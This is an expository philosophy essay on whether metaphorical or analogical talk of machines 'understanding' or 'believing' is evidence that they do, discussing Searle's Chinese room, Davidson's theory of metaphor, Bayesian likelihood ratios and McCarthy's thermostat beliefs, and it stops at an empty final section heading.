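# Whether Metaphorical or Analogical Ascriptions of Understanding to Machines Count as Evidence

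## Searle's remark about doors and adding machines

To ascribe understanding to a machine is to say or judge that it understands something. People do this every day with automatic doors, thermostats and now chatbots, though they often would not defend the words if pressed. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the late 1970s over whether such talk is a reason to believe that a machine really understands. The bluntest answer is no, which John Searle (1980) gave in a few lines of *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, an article mainly about something else.

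Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that people attribute understanding to devices "by metaphor and analogy", but that "nothing is proved by such attributions". He gave three examples from ordinary speech. People say that "the door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell" (a light sensor that detects someone approaching), that an adding machine knows how to add and subtract but not how to divide, and that a thermostat perceives changes in the temperature. He explained that people talk this way because tools extend human purposes, but his main point was that a door does not understand instructions from its photoelectric cell in at all the same sense that he understands English.

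### The program that answered questions about restaurants

Searle's 1980 article responded to work at Yale, not to any serious claim that doors understand English. Roger Schank and his colleagues there wrote programs that took in short stories and answered questions about them. One was SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism. The Yale group used "script" to mean a stored account of what normally happens in a familiar situation. In the restaurant script, the customer comes in, sits down, gets a menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves.

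Lehnert's *What Makes Sam Run?* gives a story that SAM processed. John goes to a restaurant, where the hostess seats him and gives him a menu. The waiter comes to the table, and John orders lobster. The staff serve him quickly, and he leaves a large tip before going. When asked what John ate, the program printed "Lobster."

The story never mentions that John ate anything. Human readers fill that in without noticing, and SAM filled it in too. The program matched each sentence of the story to an act in the script, then added the acts that the script places in between. This formed a causal chain in which each action led to a state and each state made the next action possible. The script places eating between ordering and leaving, so SAM added it. When asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, SAM printed that no, the hostess did. This answer also relied on Lehnert's rule for finding the point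 of a question. The script always includes someone handing over a menu, but that person can vary, so the program assumed the questioner wanted to know who it was. SAM printed "Probably" when asked whether John enjoyed the lobster.

Lehnert wrote that SAM "models processes in story understanding", which leaves open whether the model understands anything. Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson used the word more freely. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975), they wrote that SAM "is capable of using scripts to understand". Two years later, in *Plans*, a chapter of their book on scripts, they said that if all stories were built from scripts, SAM could understand any story for which it had the knowledge. They did not specify in either sentence what kind of understanding they meant. In a footnote, Searle stopped short of attributing the claims he meant to attack to Schank himself, and Schank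 agreed in his reply that his programs did not yet truly understand.

### Strong AI and the Chinese room

Searle meant to attack a position he named *strong AI*, which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states, and that its program explains how people understand. Applied to the Yale work, strong AI implies that the machine literally understands the story about the restaurant and that what the machine does explains the human ability to follow such stories. Searle did not object to *weak AI*, the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, useful for stating hypotheses exactly and testing them.

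Searle offered a thought experiment, the Chinese room, against strong AI. He knows no Chinese, and imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first by shape alone, and then a third, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers look just like a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, though he has done everything the computer does when it runs the program. Searle concludes that running the program cannot be enough for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese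 Room Argument*, the narrow conclusion is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but could not produce real understanding.

Searle makes the remark about doors after he tells the story of the Chinese room and before he takes up six replies to it. The remark is not part of the Chinese room argument, but it comes first logically because it establishes what the argument is about.

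### Why Searle needed the remark

When Searle tried out the Chinese room on AI researchers, he complained of "fancy footwork" with the word "understanding". His critics told him that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, and that whether someone understands something is often a matter for decision rather than fact. Searle agreed, but said this didn't affect his argument, which needed only clear cases where someone or something understands and clear cases where it doesn't. He understands stories in English, stories in French less well, stories in German even less well, and stories in Chinese not at all. His car and his adding machine understand nothing, he said, because "they are not in that line of business."

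Searle's remark about metaphor answers an obvious objection. People already say that an adding machine knows how to add, so why object to saying that a computer understands when it can answer questions about a lobster dinner? Searle accepts that people talk this way but denies that they mean it in the disputed sense.

Searle also wanted to stop his opponents from retreating to metaphor. Faced with the Chinese room, a defender of strong AI might say that the program does not understand as a person does, and that "understand" was only ever a manner of speaking. That reply avoids the objection, but only by claiming nothing that anyone would deny. If the sense in which Schank's computers understand stories were the one in which a door understands, Searle wrote, "the issue would not be worth discussing." He needed an opponent who meant the word literally, and he found one in Allen Newell and Herbert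 Simon, two of the founders of AI research. In the 2003 reprint of the article, Searle reports them as writing that the sense of "understanding" they claim for computers is exactly the same as for human beings. In the draft that the journal sent to commentators, he has them claim the same "kind of cognition" and cites a 1963 paper. The two wordings are not quite equivalent, since a person could hold that computers and people share a kind of cognition without having any view on what the word "understand" means. Either wording serves Searle's purpose, because both claim more for computers than the sense in which a door understands.

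Searle's remark only sets the terms of the dispute. The fact that "the door understands" is a metaphor doesn't show whether "the program understands" is one too. Searle goes on to say that the programmed computer literally understands what the car and the adding machine understand, which is nothing, and that its understanding is zero, unlike his partial understanding of German. That claim is the conclusion of the Chinese room thought experiment and depends on it for support. A reader who thinks the thought experiment fails can still agree with what Searle says about doors.

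Searle's remark is open to dispute. He takes it as a plain fact that adding machines and thermostats have no mental states, and he would reject any theory that implied otherwise. Not everyone in AI agreed; John McCarthy had written in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. If McCarthy was right, at least one of Searle's three examples, the thermostat, was badly chosen.

### What the terms mean

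Searle's phrase "metaphor and analogy" covers more than one thing. An *ascription* is saying or judging that something has a mental state or ability, such as understanding. It is *literal* if the speaker uses the mental word in its ordinary sense, the one it has when applied to people, and *metaphorical* otherwise. Someone who says that a door knows when to open is usually speaking metaphorically, because they don't mean that it knows in the way a person does. A literal ascription can still be false. A child who says that the thermostat feels the cold, and believes it, is speaking literally, but Searle and most other people would say the child is wrong.

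An *argument from analogy* infers that because one thing resembles others in known respects, it probably shares a further property they have. Somebody might argue that SAM probably understood the story about John's dinner, because it answers questions about the story much as a person would, and a person who gave those answers would have understood it. The strength of this argument depends on the resemblance, so it would be just as strong if nobody had ever applied the word "understand" to a computer. By contrast, someone can use a metaphor based on a resemblance without inferring anything from it.

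The mental states that matter here have *intentionality*, which Searle defines as the feature of certain mental states by which they are directed at objects and states of affairs in the world. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire for lobster is about lobster, but a vague anxiety with no object lacks intentionality. Intentions are one example of such states, but the term covers more than doing things on purpose. Searle adds that understanding something means both having such states and getting things right, and that his article deals only with having them. This distinction matters for the adding machine because it gets its sums right but, in his view, has no thoughts about numbers.

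### When something counts as evidence

An observation is *evidence* for a hypothesis if the observation is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The *likelihood ratio* is the first probability divided by the second, and it measures how much more probable the observation is when the hypothesis is true.

Take a woman who works in an office without windows and wonders whether it is raining. A colleague comes in with a wet umbrella. Say that on rainy days 60 of every 100 people who come in carry a wet umbrella, and on dry days only 2 in 100 do. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 2, or 30. To see what that does to her opinion, she can multiply it by the odds she started with:

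odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

If it rains on one day in five where she lives, the odds of rain before anyone came in were 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 30 gives 30 to 4, a probability of about 88 percent. If the colleague had come in without a wet umbrella, the ratio would have been 40 divided by 98, or about 0.4. A ratio below 1 is evidence against rain, so the probability would have dropped from 20 percent to about 9.

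Now suppose another colleague comes in and says "Filthy weather," as he does every morning, rain or shine. The remark is equally probable whether or not it is raining, so the ratio is 1 and the woman learns nothing about the rain from it, even on mornings when he happens to be right.

Searle's word was "proved", but a wet umbrella does not prove that it is raining either. If he meant only that figures of speech fall short of proof, hardly anyone would object, and an AI researcher could fairly answer that nobody had offered them as proof. But he also wrote that "no philosophical ice is cut" by such examples, which sounds like the stronger claim that they carry no weight. In the terms just given, people would go on saying that doors know when to open whether or not doors know anything, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

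To judge whether that is right, we need to separate three questions: what a speaker means, whether what they say is true, and whether their saying it is evidence. The child with the thermostat means her words literally and is mistaken. The man who complains about the weather every morning means what he says and is sometimes right, but his saying it is never evidence. A third colleague shakes out her coat and announces that it is raining cats and dogs. Her words are literally false and she does not mean them literally, but her saying them is excellent evidence of heavy rain and no evidence that animals are falling.

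That last case is a problem for Searle's brief statement of his point. He observes that people speak metaphorically about doors and adding machines, and concludes directly that their talk shows nothing. But a metaphorical statement can still be good evidence of something. Searle needs the narrower claim that when people say a door knows when to open, this is no evidence that the door *knows*.

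## What a metaphor shows about a machine

Searle's 1980 article contains most of an argument that talk of doors knowing things is no evidence that they do know, though he never set it out in steps. In full it would go like this:

1. When people say that a door knows when to open, they are speaking metaphorically.
2. They speak this way because tools extend human purposes, which makes it natural to describe a tool in the words people use for themselves.
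3. This cause operates whether or not the tool has a mind.
4. So the fact that people speak this way proves nothing about whether the tool has a mind.

Searle states the first, second and fourth but leaves out the third, which he needs to get from the second to the fourth. Explaining why people say something does not by itself discredit it. For example, people say that the sun is hot because they feel it warm their skin, and it would not warm them if it were cold.

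The list combines two arguments. The first premise is about what speakers mean. Someone who speaks metaphorically is not claiming that the door knows anything, so her words are not testimony that it does. The second and third premises are about why people speak as they do, and they would have the same force if everyone spoke literally. If a child believes that the thermostat feels the cold only because anything that reacts to its surroundings seems alive to her, she would believe it whether or not the thermostat felt anything.

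### Two accounts of metaphor

The first premise depends on what people are doing when they speak metaphorically, and philosophers disagree about that. In *Metaphor* (1979), Searle separated what a sentence means from what a speaker means by uttering it. The two coincide in literal speech, but a speaker using a metaphor says "S is P" and means that S is R. For example, someone who says "Sally is a block of ice" means that Sally is unemotional and unresponsive. The words keep their usual meaning, but what the speaker asserts is true if and only if that paraphrase is true.

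One of Searle's examples is "Richard is a gorilla", said of a man who is fierce, nasty and prone to violence. Searle had heard that gorillas are actually shy and sensitive, but this does not make the speaker wrong about Richard, because her claim was only about him. Similarly, a person who says that an automatic door knows when to open means, roughly, that it opens by itself when somebody approaches. If it does, she is right, whatever anyone later discovers about knowledge.

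In *What Metaphors Mean* (1978), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a metaphor means only what its words literally mean. On his view, the sentence is usually false, often absurdly so, and the speaker uses it to make the hearer notice a likeness. He compared this with lying. A woman who believes in witches might call her neighbour a witch as a metaphor or to deceive, and the words mean the same in both cases; only their use differs. He also thought that what a metaphor brings to a hearer's attention has no definite limit, and that much of it is not the sort of thing that can be true or false. Camp, in *Davidson on Metaphor*, reads the paper as a radical noncognitivism, roughly the view that a metaphor expresses no thought beyond the literal one. Davidson still defended the place of metaphors in science and law.

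On Davidson's account, "the door knows when to open" means exactly that the door knows when to open, which is false if doors know nothing. On Searle's account, the speaker is making a different claim, which is probably true. The first premise doesn't depend on who is right, because on both accounts a person can use the sentence without claiming that the door knows anything.

Davidson goes further than Searle's argument requires. He says people generally accept a sentence as a metaphor only when they take it to be false. If so, a metaphor is a sign that the speaker does not believe the literal claim, and a metaphor from someone who had investigated whether the door knows anything would be slight evidence that it does not. But hardly anyone who talks about doors has investigated whether they have minds, so the speaker's disbelief is about as weak as evidence as belief would be.

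### Intrinsic, observer-relative and as-if intentionality

A theory of metaphor does not explain what would make a mental ascription true. Searle took up this question in "Intrinsic intentionality", his 1980 reply to the commentators on his article. For Searle, actual mental states have *intrinsic* intentionality. If he says that he is hungry, or that Carter (then the American president) believes he can win the election, he is making a claim about psychological facts, which may be true or false. He contrasts this with *observer-relative* ascriptions, such as the statement that the German sentence "Es regnet" means that it is raining. The sentence has no mental states, and the statement describes how German speakers use it.

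Searle counts thermostats among the observer-relative cases. People design them to do jobs that would otherwise require a person to notice and decide, and then describe them as noticing and deciding. In his view, McCarthy mistook this way of speaking for a fact about thermostats when he said that they can have beliefs.

Thermostats and German sentences are different cases, though, because "Es regnet" literally means that it is raining. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle separated the two cases by comparing three statements. In the first, a man who has drunk nothing all day says that he is thirsty. He is ascribing *intrinsic* intentionality, and his feeling of thirst makes the statement true. In the second, he says that his lawn is thirsty, because it has had no water for a week. This intentionality is only *as-if*, which Searle stresses is not a kind of intentionality; the lawn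 merely behaves as if it had some. In the third, he says that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty". That is literally true, but the sentence gets its meaning from the people who use it, so its intentionality is *derived*.

Searle classes talk about what the thermostat or the carburettor "knows" as metaphor, like talk about the lawn. He calls such talk harmless and expects some of it to acquire new literal meanings as the metaphors die. His scheme also separates what a word means from what a machine means by it. When SAM, the restaurant program, printed "Lobster", the word meant lobster because English speakers use it that way, but it does not follow that SAM meant anything by it.

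The thirsty lawn is a problem for the second premise. Searle explains that he calls the lawn thirsty because it is in a situation in which he would be thirsty, and this explanation does not depend on anyone having built the lawn for a purpose. He also quotes a pharmacology article that calls the gut a highly intelligent organ with a developed ability to make decisions, and nobody designed the gut. So the idea that tools extend human purposes explains at most some of this talk, and likeness to a person's situation or behaviour explains some of the rest. This does not affect the third premise, because a dry lawn lacks water whether or not it feels thirst.

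Searle argues that giving up the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality leads to absurdity. Everything in nature behaves with some regularity, so everything behaves as if it were following rules or pursuing goals. A dropped stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth. If there were no difference between wanting something and behaving as if one wanted it, the stone would have desires, and so would everything else. This is a good argument that the distinction exists, but it does not show which things have intrinsic intentionality, and Searle himself was unsure what to say about grasshoppers and fleas.

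### The door in numbers

The third premise bears directly on evidence, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that if automatic doors knew nothing, 30 of every 100 people would still say that the doors know when to open. According to the premise, the habit works the same way if the doors do know, so the figure would still be 30. The likelihood ratio is therefore 30 divided by 30, or 1. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the doors know anything multiplies those odds by 1, which leaves them unchanged. Hearing it from more people doesn't change the odds either, because each report only multiplies them by 1 again.

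Searle might object to putting a probability on the matter. In 1992 he denied that people hold a "hypothesis" that other people are conscious and that chairs and computers are not. He thought such convictions belong to a background of habits that nobody normally has to justify. But in his 1980 reply he had granted that the thermostat's lack of beliefs is an empirical fact, open to disconfirmation. If evidence could overturn it, we can ask whether a given observation counts as such evidence.

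Searle knew the difference between lacking proof and lacking reasons. In the 1992 book he is quite confident that his computer is unconscious, but adds that neither he nor anyone else can prove it. His argument about doors rules out proof and may also rule out evidence, depending on how strongly we interpret the third premise.

On a weak reading, the premise is only that the habit is enough to make people talk this way, even about tools without minds. That is surely true, so the talk can't prove that a machine has a mind, but it could still be evidence, because a mind might make the talk more common. Suppose a door with a mind would sometimes hold itself open for a woman who had dropped her bag out of the sensor's range. Suppose 50 people in 100 would therefore say it knows when to open, compared with 30 in 100 for a door without a mind. The likelihood ratio would be 50/30, or about 1.7,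 so hearing the remark would be weak evidence, raising a one-in-1,000 chance that the door has a mind to about one in 600.

Searle needs the stronger reading to get a ratio of 1. On that reading, people would talk this way equally often whether or not the door had a mind. This is easy to accept for the doors people actually meet. People describe what they have seen these doors do, which is open when a sensor detects somebody and otherwise stay shut. If a door had a mind that made no difference to this behavior, nobody would talk about it differently.

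### What a hearer can learn from the metaphor

The calculation so far assumes that everyone knows how the door works. Now suppose a woman is carrying boxes to an unfamiliar room in a building where half the doors are automatic and half have handles. A colleague tells her not to worry about her hands being full, because that door "knows when to open." If 30 in 100 people would say this of an automatic door, and one in 100 would say it of a door with a handle, by mistake or as a joke, the likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that the door has a sensor is 30. She started at even odds, so she can now be about 97 percent sure that the door has a sensor and that she won't have to put the boxes down.

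If a colleague tells a woman that a door "knows when to open," then on Searle's account of metaphor he has told her that the door opens by itself. On Davidson's account, he has prompted her to think of how a door could resemble somebody who knows when to open it, and the obvious answer is that it has an automatic mechanism. Davidson wrote that a metaphor can make people appreciate a fact, as a picture or a bump on the head can, without stating it. On either account, she ends up expecting a sensor.

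She has also learned a little about the door's mind. Suppose she thinks an automatic door has a one in a thousand chance of knowing when to open, and a door with a handle has no chance. Before her colleague spoke, she thought this door was equally likely to be either type, so its chance was one in two thousand. Now she is nearly sure it is automatic, so its chance is almost one in a thousand. The remark has nearly doubled the probability that the door knows when to open, but only because it is evidence that the door has a sensor.

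Once she reaches the door and sees the sensor, the probability is one in a thousand, and it would have been the same if her colleague had kept quiet. Statisticians say that one fact *screens off* another when, once the first is known, the second makes no further difference to the probability of a hypothesis. Here the sensor screens off the remark:

probability that the door knows, given the sensor and the remark = probability that the door knows, given the sensor alone

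This refines Searle's point. "The door knows when to open" bears on whether the door knows only for a hearer who has yet to find out what the door does, and only through what the hearer can infer from it about what the door does. Likewise, someone who has never heard of SAM can gather from "SAM understands stories" that it probably answers questions about stories. A person who has already read SAM's answers and knows how the program produced them learns nothing more about SAM from the word "understands".

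Searle's reply to a more ambitious example has the same structure, though he did not use the term "screening off". Some critics asked him to imagine a robot with a computer in its skull, programmed to match a human brain synapse by synapse, whose behaviour nobody could tell from a person's. Searle agreed that it would be rational, even "irresistible", to suppose that this robot had mental states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He then supposed that we look inside and find a man matching meaningless symbols by rules, with no idea that they steer a robot. Searle says we would then regard the robot as an ingenious dummy. We had taken its behaviour as a sign of a mind because we assumed that something like a mind produced it, and once we know what did produce it, the behaviour gives us no further evidence of a mind.

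However, knowing the mechanism settles less than Searle suggests. We learn which facts to look at, but we still have to decide what they are evidence for. Searle thinks that finding a formal program inside is a reason to withdraw the ascription. A defender of strong AI thinks that understanding consists in having the right program, and would take the same discovery as confirmation. If we had to withdraw the ascription whenever we could explain the behaviour without mentioning a mind, a complete account of somebody's neurons would make us withdraw it for people too. Searle answers that brains cause mental states and programs by themselves do not, but that claim depends on the Chinese room argument, and the remark about doors does not support it.

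### When nobody agrees that it is a metaphor

The argument works well for doors because hardly anyone thinks that doors know things. The most serious objection to it is that it depends on this agreement. In a disputed case, the two sides disagree partly about the first premise, that the ascription is metaphorical. If Davidson is right that people generally accept a sentence as a metaphor only when they take it to be false, then someone who hears "the program understands the story" as a metaphor has already decided that the program doesn't understand, so he can't use the metaphor to support that decision.

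Davidson gives an example in which the same words go from metaphorical to literal because people's beliefs change. When searchers sighted Ernest Hemingway's wrecked plane in Africa, the *New York Mirror* ran the headline "Hemingway Lost in Africa", using "lost" to suggest that he was dead. Hemingway turned out to be alive, and the paper left the headline for people to read literally. Beliefs about computers could change in the same way, so a sentence that one generation hears as a figure of speech might strike the next as a plain report.

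In his reply to his commentators, Searle says we know that thermostats have no mental life at all, and that it is "equally clear" that ascriptions to cars, computers and adding machines are observer-relative. Most of his critics would have agreed about cars, but the argument was about computers. Robert Wilensky, one of the commentators, wrote that it didn't much bother his intuitions to hear that a computer understands or knows something. He found belief a little harder to accept, and love or pain much harder. Evidently, it was not clear to him that "the computer understands" was a metaphor.

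One solution would be a test for intrinsic intentionality that does not depend on how the words strike anyone. Jeffrey Whitmer, a philosopher at Northern Illinois University, was asked for such a test when he defended Searle's distinction at a discussion. In *Concluding Remarks*, he gave Searle's answer, which is to take the thing apart, or investigate it in some other way, and find out whether it has causal powers like the brain's. He asked his audience to imagine that one of them behaved like any other human being but, when opened up, turned out to be full of sand and operated by extraterrestrials. We would then doubt that this person had any thoughts. Whitmer admitted that such judgements can be mistaken, but he reasonably thought that knowledge does not require certainty.

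The test is sound in principle and easy to apply to sand or a remote control, but nobody could have used it to settle the question about computers. Searle conceded in 1980 that neither he nor, apparently, anyone else knew how the brain produces mental states, so nobody could say which of its powers to look for in a machine. Even if the test worked perfectly, it would examine the machine and would not show whether people who say it understands are speaking metaphorically.

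A better reply is to ask speakers whether they meant an ascription metaphorically, rather than try to decide from outside. If an AI researcher says a program understands stories, then explains that this was a manner of speaking, no one can cite her words in support of strong AI. She might be dodging. Davidson points out that a man who lies by calling someone a Communist can always plead afterwards that he meant it metaphorically. But even if she is dodging, she has withdrawn her claim that the program understands.

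If instead she says that she meant it literally, as Newell and Simon did, Searle's first premise doesn't apply to her. She may well be right, but she needs a reason for thinking so. The fact that people already say such things about computers can't be her reason, since they also say them about doors. She will presumably point to what the program does or how it works. Anyone with the printouts and the program can assess that evidence directly, and her use of the word "understands" adds nothing to it.

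This reply succeeds, but it lets Searle conclude only that believers in machine understanding can't appeal to the way people talk, and that sceptics can't appeal to the fact that some of that talk is metaphor.

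## Ascriptions defended by their usefulness

Believers in machine understanding can't rest their case on the way people talk about machines, but they can ask whether talking that way is useful. Someone who says a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold may then correctly predict what it will do, or work out why the heating has failed. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defended mental ascriptions on these grounds a year before Searle's article appeared.

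### When an ascription is legitimate and when it is useful

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) set two standards for ascribing beliefs or desires to a machine. An ascription is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is *useful* when it helps people understand how the machine is built, what it has done or will do, or how to repair or improve it. An ascription can meet one standard without meeting the other. Ascription is most straightforward for simple machines of known structure, such as thermostats, where hardly anyone needs it, and most useful for things whose structure people know very incompletely.

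McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time. He refused to discuss objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities", because he thought the machines of his day each had only a few such qualities, which differed from machine to machine. He also did not think a machine's complexity determined whether to ascribe mental qualities to it. A car is more complex than a thermostat, but he found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars.

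McCarthy gave six reasons to use mental words about a program even when one has its complete code and could, in principle, find out what it will do by simulating it. First, people usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and what they do know about it may be easiest to express as a belief or a goal. Second, a simulation may run a billion times too slowly. Third, no finite number of simulations yields a general statement about how the program behaves. Fourth, beliefs and goals may be easier to follow than the code. Fifth, they are probably closer to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. Sixth, they may be the best way to say how two programs differ. He called all these reasons *epistemological*, meaning that they come from limits on what people can find out and calculate, and none of them requires belief to be something extra that the code leaves out.

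One of McCarthy's examples is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If a user complains that the system won't run his job, perhaps the system believes that he doesn't want to run it, that he has just run it, or that he has used up his quota. McCarthy pointed out that a person can often test such hypotheses while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works inside.

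### Judging a whole set of beliefs

If usefulness were the only standard, people could ascribe more or less what they liked. McCarthy therefore proposed a way to criticise ascriptions. He wrote B(s, p) for "in state s, the machine believes sentence p". For a single machine whose structure we know, we could define belief with a table that lists every state the machine can be in and the sentences it believes when it is in that state. He thought it impossible to write one such definition for all machines.

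His alternative was a *second-order* definition, which is a test for tables:

β(W, M, B) = "B is a good account of the beliefs of machine M in world W"

A good account need not ascribe true beliefs. It has to ascribe the beliefs that we would expect the machine to have, and McCarthy offered some deliberately vague criteria for that. The main ones are:

- **Obvious consequences.** If the machine believes certain things, it should also believe enough of what obviously follows from them.
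- **Reasonable change.** New beliefs should follow from old ones, or come from observation or from messages, and they should not change too fast.
- **Consistency.** The beliefs should contradict each other as little as possible, though people and machines will sometimes have inconsistent ones.
- **Action towards goals.** Some beliefs have the form "it would be good if ...", and the machine should do what it believes will bring those things about.
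- **Economy.** Of two tables that account equally well for what the machine does and how its state changes, the one with fewer beliefs is better.

If several tables pass, the machine believes a sentence in a given state only if all the reasonably good tables include that belief for that state. The test applies to whole tables because no prediction follows from a single belief without a goal. The person ascribing the beliefs can write the sentences in any convenient language, and nobody has to suppose that the machine stores them.

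A stone is ascribed no beliefs. It doesn't change state or behave, so an empty table of beliefs is the simplest one that accounts for everything about it.

McCarthy's simple thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above, and in between it leaves the heat as it is. If someone sets it to 20 degrees, his table looks like this:

| Room temperature | What the thermostat believes | What it does |
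|---|---|---|
| 19 degrees or below | "The room is too cold" | turns the heat on |
| between 19 and 21 | "The room is OK" | leaves the heat as it is |
| 21 degrees or above | "The room is too hot" | turns the heat off |

It also has one goal, "The room should be OK". It has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

Two worse tables show how the criteria work. If the first and third beliefs were swapped, the thermostat would heat a room that it believed to be too hot, contrary to its goal, and its beliefs would no longer match what it measures. Another table might keep the three beliefs and add, in every state, the belief that Wellington won at Waterloo. That table fits the behaviour just as well as the original, but the extra belief fails the criterion of economy because it does not help explain the behaviour. The original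 table meets the criteria easily, partly because there is so little to check.

McCarthy conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to thermostats to study them, and said he insisted on the example partly to provoke. He claimed one modest benefit, that the same three beliefs describe thermostats that measure temperature by quite different mechanisms.

McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat believes "The room is too cold", but he saw no need to say that it *understands* the concept "too cold", since the internal structure of that sentence is part of our language and not of the thermostat's. Someone who has the concept can also think that the soup is too cold, whereas the thermostat has a single state that we describe in five words. He called understanding fundamental and difficult, and suggested that it should involve knowing a collection of facts, including general laws from which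 one can work out the answers to questions. Anyone who cites him to support the claim that machines understand would have to show that they meet this standard, which is much higher than the one for having a belief.

### The overheated house

McCarthy's house had one thermostat upstairs and one downstairs, each of which controlled, through a central system, when hot water flowed to its part of the house. Another thermostat controlled when the furnace heated the water. When it was once too hot upstairs, the household considered two explanations: either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold upstairs, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Both explanations were wrong, as a stuck valve had kept the controller from turning off the flow of water. A plumber found the fault. In the meantime, the household shut everything down until the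 whole house had cooled, then let both floors warm up together.

The mental words were somewhat useful in this story because they sort the possible faults by location. If a thermostat has a false belief, the fault is in the sensing. If its belief is true and it tries to act but fails, the fault is somewhere between the controller and the water. This suggests first holding a thermometer next to the upstairs thermostat to see whether the thermostat is calling for heat in a room that is already at 25 degrees. The story also led McCarthy to imagine an improved system that would know whether its actions had succeeded and report when they hadn't.

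But finding the valve did not depend on talk of beliefs, and both of the hypotheses about beliefs were false. Each hypothesis can also be stated without mentioning beliefs. "The upstairs thermostat mistakenly believes it is too cold" becomes "the upstairs thermostat is signalling cold in a warm room", and a plumber who thought it nonsense to speak of thermostats believing things would make the same checks in the same order. The valve was just as likely to stick whether or not thermostats have beliefs, so finding it stuck is no evidence either way. The diagnosis does confirm that the house contained parts that registered the temperature and acted on it. If that is all there is to having a belief, then the thermostats had beliefs, but Searle thought there was a lot more to it.

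### A mind in every telephone

Searle liked to tell how he once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy answered that it had three: that it was too hot, too cold and just right. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints the story from one of Searle's books, where Searle calls McCarthy's view his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for computers and says he admires McCarthy's courage.

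Searle raised two serious objections to this defence in his 1980 article. The first is that minds would be everywhere. If the thermostat, a "hunk of metal on the wall", has beliefs in the sense in which our spouses and children have them, he argued, then so do the telephone, the tape recorder and the light switch, and AI can no longer explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. The second is that the difference between the mental and the non-mental must lie in the things themselves, not in the observer. Otherwise anyone could choose to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. Searle also asked his readers to consider that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He thought the thermostat was obviously not a candidate for any of these, though he admitted that he was asserting this without argument.

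McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he held no such "pantheistic notion". He wrote that it is useful to ascribe beliefs only to systems about which someone's knowledge is best expressed that way, and that the beliefs must satisfy axioms of the kind he had described. Thermostats are sometimes such systems. You can tell a child that if she holds a candle under the thermostat, she will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and it will switch off the furnace. She may know nothing about how the device works, but she knows what it is to fool someone, so she can predict what the furnace will do.

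He also compared beliefs in thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. If people dealt only with empty sets and sets with one member, they wouldn't need numbers, but nobody leaves 0 and 1 out of the number system for that reason. Likewise, a theory of belief should cover the simplest cases as well as the interesting ones.

The reply deals with the first objection, because on McCarthy's criteria stones have no beliefs, cars probably have none, and nothing commits him to saying that telephones do. The comparison with 0 and 1 is less convincing. Zero belongs with the other numbers because it obeys the same laws of arithmetic, but Searle and McCarthy disagreed about whether a thermostat's "belief" obeys the same laws as a person's. The comparison explains why someone who already accepts McCarthy's theory would want to include thermostats, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept the theory.

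The candle example makes Searle's second objection harder to answer. Talk of belief is the best way for the child to express what she knows about the thermostat, but a heating engineer knows how the device works and doesn't need it. It would be very odd if whether the thermostat had beliefs depended on who was describing it. McCarthy could reply that only the usefulness of an ascription varies from speaker to speaker, not its legitimacy. But an ascription is legitimate only if it expresses the same information about a machine as about a person. A person who believes that the room is too cold normally understands what "too cold" means, and McCarthy denied that the thermostat does, so the information is at best partly the same.

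McCarthy (1983) returned to this problem in a popular article, *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*. He observed that saying a dog wants to go out is informative because the statement is connected with what the dog has done and may do next, and because it corresponds to similar statements about people. The speaker isn't claiming that the dog can put together the thought "I want to go out", or even that it knows it is a dog. McCarthy thought we could speak of machines in the same way. He approved of the instructions for an electric blanket that warned users not to put the control on a radiator, because it would then "think" the entire room was hot and make the bed too cold. He said the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks.

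I wouldn't rely too heavily on the example of the dog, since even Searle ascribed mental states to dogs, partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours.

A thermostat has nothing of the kind, so only its behaviour supports ascribing wants and beliefs to it. McCarthy was also stricter about behaviour than his critics acknowledged. He called it silly to say "This terminal hates me!" and bash the machine, and he warned that people easily fool themselves when they want to believe something.

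McCarthy's best answer to the charge that a machine's mental states would depend on who was interpreting it came in a later note on Searle (McCarthy, 1986), where he compared interpreting a machine to breaking a cipher. In a simple cipher, where each letter stands for another, about 20 letters of text are enough to leave only one solution that makes sense. A codebreaker can also check that solution by using it to decode new messages. By the same reasoning, people can't interpret a machine's states however they like. An interpretation has to be more than convenient, because a wrong one will fail when the machine does something new.

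### Prediction as all there is to belief

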